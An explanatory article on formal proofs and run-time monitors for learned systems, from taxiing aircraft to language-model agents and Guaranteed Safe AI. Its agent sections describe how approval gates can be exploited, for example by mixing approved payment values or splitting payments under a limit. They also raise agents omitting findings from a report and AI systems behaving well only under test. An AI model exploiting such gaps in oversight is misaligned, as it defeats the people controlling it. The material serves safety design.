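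Now suppose the monitor gets the distance from a neural network that interprets camera images and overestimates distances by 10%. When the obstacle is 48 metres away, the network reports 52.8 metres, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If the error stays at 10%, the monitor brakes at a true distance of about 45.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h.

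The proof is still sound, as it was when fake satellite signals gave the geofence a wrong position. It shows that the vehicle stops in time if the distance given to the monitor is never greater than the true distance, and here it was greater. The guarantee depends on inputs that the monitor does not check, so a learned component that supplies one of them is part of the trusted base.

If engineers know that the estimate is never more than 10% too high, they can raise the threshold to 55 metres. But somebody has to establish that 10% limit, and tests on sample images are evidence only about similar images. A second network may not help much either, because networks trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the alternative of combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together.

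The braking figure is also an assumption. On a wet road where the vehicle slows by only 3 m/s every second, it needs almost 77 metres. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends giving the learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold. This vehicle's monitor would therefore have to check the road surface as well as the distance.

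### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A shield is a monitor that checks each action the controller chooses and blocks the unsafe ones, during training, operation or both. The controller can still choose any action the shield doesn't block.

If the same vehicle has brakes that respond at once and a controller that chooses a new action every half second, it again needs more than 50 metres to hold its speed. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 10.25 metres in that half second and reaches 21 m/s, from which braking takes 44.1 metres, so it needs more than 54.35 metres. With the obstacle 52 metres away, the shield allows the controller to hold its speed but not to accelerate.

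A shield also needs the distance. An unreliable network can report a range of distances, calibrated on sample data to contain the true distance with a chosen probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every distance in the range. At 95%, the range would miss the true distance in about one decision in 20, or once every 10 seconds here. Most misses would be harmless, but this is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every case. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tries this kind of shield on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera.

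### Boeing's taxiing network

That taxiing problem comes from TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A conventional, handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

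Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system in a flight simulator. They ran more than 4,000 trials of 30 seconds each, varying the weather and the time of day and starting the aircraft up to 8 metres from the runway centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of trials and left the runway in 9.1%.

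When the researchers repeated the failed trials with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, at an intersection where another runway hid the markings, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The afternoon problem disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

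Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. Another version, trained on more evenly spread conditions, succeeded in 83% of trials and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still could not handle the intersection.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the probability of such failures instead of simulating them. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. For one of the three classes of heading, the network was right 67.5% of the time. A model checker could then combine these rates with a simple model of the aircraft and its controller to calculate the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

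They also added a guard that accepts an image only if it satisfies rules extracted from the network, and 82.1% of the images did. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of consecutive failures. The model gives every image the same 17.9% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results, so the probability of three consecutive failures is 0.6%. But real images taken moments apart look much alike, so a shadow that spoils one will probably spoil the next. The analysis also assumes that the sample images represent the aircraft's operating conditions and that those conditions do not change.

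*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a run-time assurance system that engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built around the taxiing network. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without the network, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and acceleration measurements respectively. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component predicts where the aircraft would stop and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

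The engineers used formal specifications to generate the selector and the component that gives the orders, with proofs that both are correct. They also used AGREE, the tool from HACMS, to check the contracts between components. To test the system, they deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations used defects the engineers had planted, so they do not show how often the system would miss a real one.

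The monitors are also less independent than they look. The image-processing monitor periodically corrects the satellite monitor, and the acceleration monitor starts from another monitor's estimate. If image processing mistook a crossing runway's line for the right one, the error could spread to the other two. The proofs about the selector would still hold, because they do not cover the accuracy of the estimates.

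### Collision avoidance in flight

The same programme later flew a neural network on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in a live demonstration in Washington State in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which plans a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. The researchers trained it for the equivalent of about three years of flying. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters it succeeded 98% of the time, and most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. They concluded that the network needed a safety layer on top.

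*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines that layer. The network and a conventional backup planner each produce a route. The run-time assurance software predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, then chooses a route that keeps them far enough apart. The demonstration scenarios included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. The choice depends on predicting the other aircraft's path correctly, and an unexpected turn could make that prediction wrong.

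Collins engineers also analysed the network directly with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. They found that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not always turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum permitted distance. Engineers can use this kind of analysis to find mistakes to correct in training, while the monitor guards against those they have not found.

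Commercial developers are now testing the approach too. Writing about its own product, Shield AI (2025), a maker of autonomy software for military aircraft, reported flight tests of a run-time assurance system and plans to offer it to customers by mid-2026.

### What aviation regulators are working on

Aircraft software normally has to satisfy the DO-178C standard. Engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all of it, which helps reveal behavior that nobody asked for. Neither method works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a few tests can exercise all the code while leaving almost every possible input untried.

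ASTM's drone standard *F3269-21* (2021) addresses this problem with run-time assurance, and its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. According to Cofer's 2020 presentation, the hope behind the standard is that if regulators accept the monitor and the surrounding design, manufacturers could keep improving the complex function inside without having the whole drone recertified.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated more on evidence about the learned component itself. In 2023, EASA and Collins published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study of how formal methods could support certification. Its test case was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. Researchers checked the network's robustness and stability, and whether its output always moves in the right direction when an input changes. For example, more wear should never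 lengthen the predicted life.

In a second project, done for EASA, Airbus Protect and two partners looked for practical ways to show that training data are representative and that a network will handle inputs it has not seen. Both projects produced research findings, not binding rules.

Aviation's main standard for learned components, the joint European and American ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development in 2026, according to Kirov's talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* at a conference that year. According to *GURU* (2026), the draft standard and EASA guidance from 2024 and 2026 place learned components in a development process with independent verification.

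In 2023, Cofer suggested starting with networks whose failure would have minor consequences, or with networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input. ACAS Xu is in the second group. The taxiing network is in neither, and Cofer did not yet expect complex networks like it to meet the objectives for critical functions.

### Machine-checked rules for software agents

The same design can constrain a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Each action is a call to a tool, so developers can put a gate between the model and its tools to check every call. The fallback is usually to refuse the call.

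For example, a company might mark some files as secret and forbid the agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read one. The gate records whether the agent has read a secret file. Every action the gate permits preserves the invariant that no secret data has left the company, whatever the model outputs.

*Tether* (2026) proves properties of this kind in Lean for sequences of any length. Its test policy has 24 rules, 7 of which keep secret data out of the text the model works from. A language model writes the proof, and Lean checks it.

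The gate also needs reliable facts. Suppose an airline allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking. If the gate relied on the agent's claim about when the customer booked, a mistaken or manipulated agent could obtain any refund. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, accepts facts only from the results of actual tool calls and what the user types. Its gates decide in microseconds without calling a language model, but they enforce any mistake in the policy exactly as written.

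Other rules restrict how information flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves in Lean that its interpreter, the program that runs the agents, enforces such rules. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret data, an observer sees the same outputs with the same probabilities. The theorem covers probabilities because a language model's responses vary at random. The theorem does not cover whether a run finishes, so an agent could still reveal something about the secret data by never stopping.

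### When every single action is permitted

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, where a malicious web page might plant an instruction that takes effect weeks later. Its main theorem is that every value reaching a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, is one the user typed or one that somebody approved, character for character, for that tool. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests on planted instructions. Lean has checked the theorems for a single user, but outsiders currently have to request the proofs.

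An approval applies to a value and a tool, but not to a purpose or to the other values in the same call. Suppose a user approves a payment of £40 to a chess club and another of £4,000 to a builder. The agent could then pay £4,000 to the chess club without violating the theorem, because the user has approved both the amount and the account for the payment tool.

A rule that approves whole payments would prevent this, but an agent could still do harm through a series of individually allowed payments. Under a limit of £500 per payment, it could make ten payments of £490 and spend £4,900. A gate that keeps a running total can stop this if somebody thought to write that rule and no second agent can spend from the same account under a separate total.

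Some harmful actions are hard to describe in any rule about tools and data. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a safety report, and the agent leaves out the most serious finding. It has read a file it was allowed to read and written to a document it was allowed to change. A gate could detect the omission only by judging what the text means, and we have no exact specification for that. The HACMS designers had a similar problem with authorised commands that would crash the aircraft.

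Developers can have a second language model make such judgements. Jiang and colleagues let a person, a model or both give approvals. But their theorem assumes every approval is correct, so when a model gives one, the guarantee again depends on a learned component, as it did for the vehicle that relied on its camera.

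## Whether proofs can cover general-purpose AI systems

Each guarantee described so far rules out a particular harm, such as a collision or a leaked file. Some researchers hope to prove the much broader claim that a general-purpose AI system, which can take on almost any task, will not cause serious harm. Sceptics doubt that anyone can even state such a theorem precisely. Others would use proofs for the software around the AI and other methods for the AI itself.

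### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to surround an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

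One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI system proposes a sequence, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification sets a maximum risk. The machine makes the sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk is below that maximum. Because the verifier checks the output, nobody has to understand the network that proposed it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

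"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. The scale for world models runs from having none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top grade of specification encodes everything that people want in every situation, and the top grade of verifier produces a proof short enough for a person to read. A high grade for one component does not make up for a low grade in another.

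A simple calculation from the paper shows how much the model's accuracy matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then

P(the AI meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To get 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves another period. But if the model is no better by then, errors keep accumulating. Somebody also has to estimate ε from evidence, because the proof does not supply it.

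People are especially hard to model, so the paper suggests having the model allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to check every behaviour in the set. seL4's proof does this for user programs, which may do anything their permissions allow. For a car, the model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A pedestrian 20 metres from the car's path then cannot reach it within 6 seconds, whatever the pedestrian intends.

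### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and propose that powerful deployed systems mostly stop using neural networks. AI would still discover useful algorithms, but would then rewrite them as conventional programs with proofs. Special hardware would check each proof and would not run a program without one. A criminal who stole an AI model could not run it on this hardware.

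To get from a network to a program, researchers can either have a language model write the program directly or extract it from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the first approach may require an AI system already as capable as a human, and some researchers think waiting for such a system would be too late.

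They apply the idea to a terrorist who wants to release an engineered virus. Software would not design the virus, DNA machines would not make it, and drones would not spread it, because none of them could obtain the required proof of safety. The plan would fail if any one of these safeguards worked.

seL4 is their evidence that people can build and prove a whole operating system, though with "gargantuan effort" that AI would have to replace. From cryptography they take the practice of stating what an adversary can do and then proving security against every attack within those limits. They want engineers to extend this to physical devices.

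Their claim that this is the only path to safe, controllable AI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it.

If a finite machine with a complete description is safe, then a proof of its safety exists, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But one megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible states, so the proof can be far too long for anyone to find. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody has found a proof. For harm in the outside world, nobody has a complete set of axioms from which to start a proof.

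### The case against

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly answered Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, who had written *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The critics accept that proofs work for software, but they argue that a proof about harm in the world also needs a definition of harm, a model of the world and measurements of its current state, and that nobody has adequate versions of these.

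Harm is difficult to define because it depends on circumstances. Advice to stop taking a medicine could save one patient and kill another, and a chatbot may not have the information to tell them apart. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that simple proxies for harm are risky. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

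The models fall far short in the DNA example. To predict whether a new virus would be dangerous, a verifier would need to know what the virus does in a human body over months or years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds calls the task "wildly past the state of the art" and points out that biologists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

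Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of whatever it models. In 2024, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about a million petabytes, and it would still not show what the cells were doing at a given moment. Dalrymple and colleagues grant in a footnote that the laws of physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

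A buyer must also be able to tell that a proof applies to the system they are using. A customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which program is running remotely. Ammann's later work for the British government's research agency lists this as an unsolved problem too.

Some academic critics argue that safety proofs for advanced AI are impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts such a proof is feasible and notes that it might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable and gives unverifiability as one of five reasons.

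These arguments are weaker than the practical ones. No tool can verify every possible program, but engineers can design particular programs so that a proof is possible, as the seL4 team did. Haider also defines complete control as both full predictability and full adherence to safety requirements, but a safety proof does not need full predictability. For example, the cruise controller's proof held whichever permitted action the controller chose.

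### Replies

One reply is that the critics attack a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can contain probabilities, so Guaranteed Safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero. This is true of Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, but less so of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of systems that provably never lie or invent bioweapons. Even a bound on probability needs a model accurate enough to support it.

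Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it supports a well-documented risk estimate as much as it supports a guarantee.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the result of only one and can pick one that is easy to predict.

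Engineers can sometimes avoid modeling a complicated system, such as the human body, by choosing a stricter specification. A DNA synthesis machine that rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of the body, because comparing sequences is an ordinary software task. The list would miss a newly designed pathogen. A machine that made only sequences on an approved list would reject the new pathogen, but also every new medicine.

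The disagreement is sharpest over how to model people. Ammann wrote that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone would construct a set of behaviours certain to include every real human response. If the set contains every conceivable reaction to a message, some reaction will lead to harm, and the verifier can approve almost nothing. If engineers narrow the set, the guarantee depends on whether they kept every reaction a real person might have. The pedestrian is easier to model because a limit on walking speed is simple to state and check.

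In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the run-time monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong, an error the proof cannot detect. Another commenter in the same discussion overlooked this purpose, approving of run-time monitoring but thinking a real guarantee would make it pointless.

### Proofs about what a network has learned

Researchers can also try to prove something about the network itself instead of checking its outputs. Network verifiers like those used on ACAS Xu work without an explanation of what the network is doing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such explanations to shorten proofs about how well a network performs. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number from a short list.

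Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. If researchers work out that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, they could use that explanation in a shorter proof. This proof could check the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers to see whether the larger one gets more attention, then bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

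Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main difficulty was that an explanation leaves many small errors with no apparent pattern. The proof has to allow for them adding up in the worst way, which weakens the bound.

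In later work, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Both tasks have exact answers and few enough inputs to list. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and most useful prompts have no single right answer. A bound on average accuracy is much weaker than a safety guarantee, because an attacker can search for inputs on which the network fails.

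### What cheaper proofs have changed

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones and expected AI to take them over soon. The AI-written proofs of 2026, including those for Signal's library and Microsoft's SymCrypt, suggest that they were right. But the critics' main objections were about specifications and models, so these proofs settle only part of the dispute.

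The 2026 proofs also concern conventional software, whose intended behaviour people could state. None turned a language model's general skills into a verified program. Tegmark (2026) still left the specifications to people in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, at the April launch of the project to verify Signal.

Businesses are now pursuing the same kind of work. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that Clark Barrett, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, helped found a company that uses AI to verify software.

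### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice since mid-2024. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. Dalrymple, who led it at first, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs before they take effect.

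In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

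ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of its projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that one of its founding hypotheses was that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that AI progress had disproved this. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run the same model without one.

Ammann, who has since taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. A funding call that closed on 1 July invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

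ARIA presents HACMS as the precedent for this work. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Power grids and water systems now use internet connections in place of dedicated wires, and Dalrymple gives the example of a verified firewall for those connections.

None of this shows that Guaranteed Safe AI cannot work. ARIA cited the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics as its reasons. The new tools are still meant to handle physical processes and neural networks. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and it will no longer run the larger physical demonstrations that would have tested the critics' main objections.

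### How far the precedents carry over

The earlier successes each relied on features that a general-purpose AI system only partly shares.

| Precedent | What a general-purpose AI system shares with it | What the AI system lacks |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | a defined interface, through which all its inputs and outputs pass | a specification of correct behaviour, and code that people wrote to follow it |
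| Cryptographic code | calculations that engineers can describe exactly | a standard that fixes the right answer for every input |
| TLS 1.3 | hostile users, whom a proof can allow to send anything | a small set of message types, and a precise list of what an attacker must not achieve |
| HACMS aircraft | surrounding software that engineers can divide and isolate | a reason to treat authorised commands as legitimate, since the AI may issue harmful ones itself |
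| ACAS X | outputs that a checker can examine before they take effect | a handful of numerical inputs, simple equations of motion, and a definition of harm as a distance |

HACMS is the most misleading of these if taken as evidence about AI behaviour. Its verified software confined an attacker to a partition that did nothing important. A company usually deploys an AI agent to do important things, so it has to give the agent some of the permissions that HACMS withheld from the attacker.

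### Proving the software around the AI

The features in the middle column are enough for the more limited plan of verifying the chips, operating systems, cryptography and tool interfaces that an AI system depends on. Such proofs could make it much harder for an outsider to steal a model, or for the model to break out of its confined environment. These components have familiar kinds of specification, and AI agents can now write many of the proofs. Hardware needs particular care because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machine, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

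Proofs can cover some of a general-purpose AI system's work if the system writes a program for people to check and run instead of acting directly. Suppose a hospital wants help with an insulin pump. An AI system could write the control program and a proof that the pump never delivers more than 5 units in any hour. The hospital would run the program without the AI, so nothing the AI did later could break the limit. Doctors would still have to decide whether 5 units is safe for the patient and check that the pump delivers the amount the program orders.

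*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this method among its priorities and describes it as a form of capability reduction, because only part of what an AI system has learned can be turned into verified code. A physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but usually cannot write down how to recognise their own mother. People use general-purpose AI for many tasks of the second kind, such as interpreting images and holding conversations, and these make up a large part of its use.

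Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified tools, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. He argues that developers who offered only verified programs could not compete with those who offered generally capable AI. Developers who offer both still need another way to make the general system safe.
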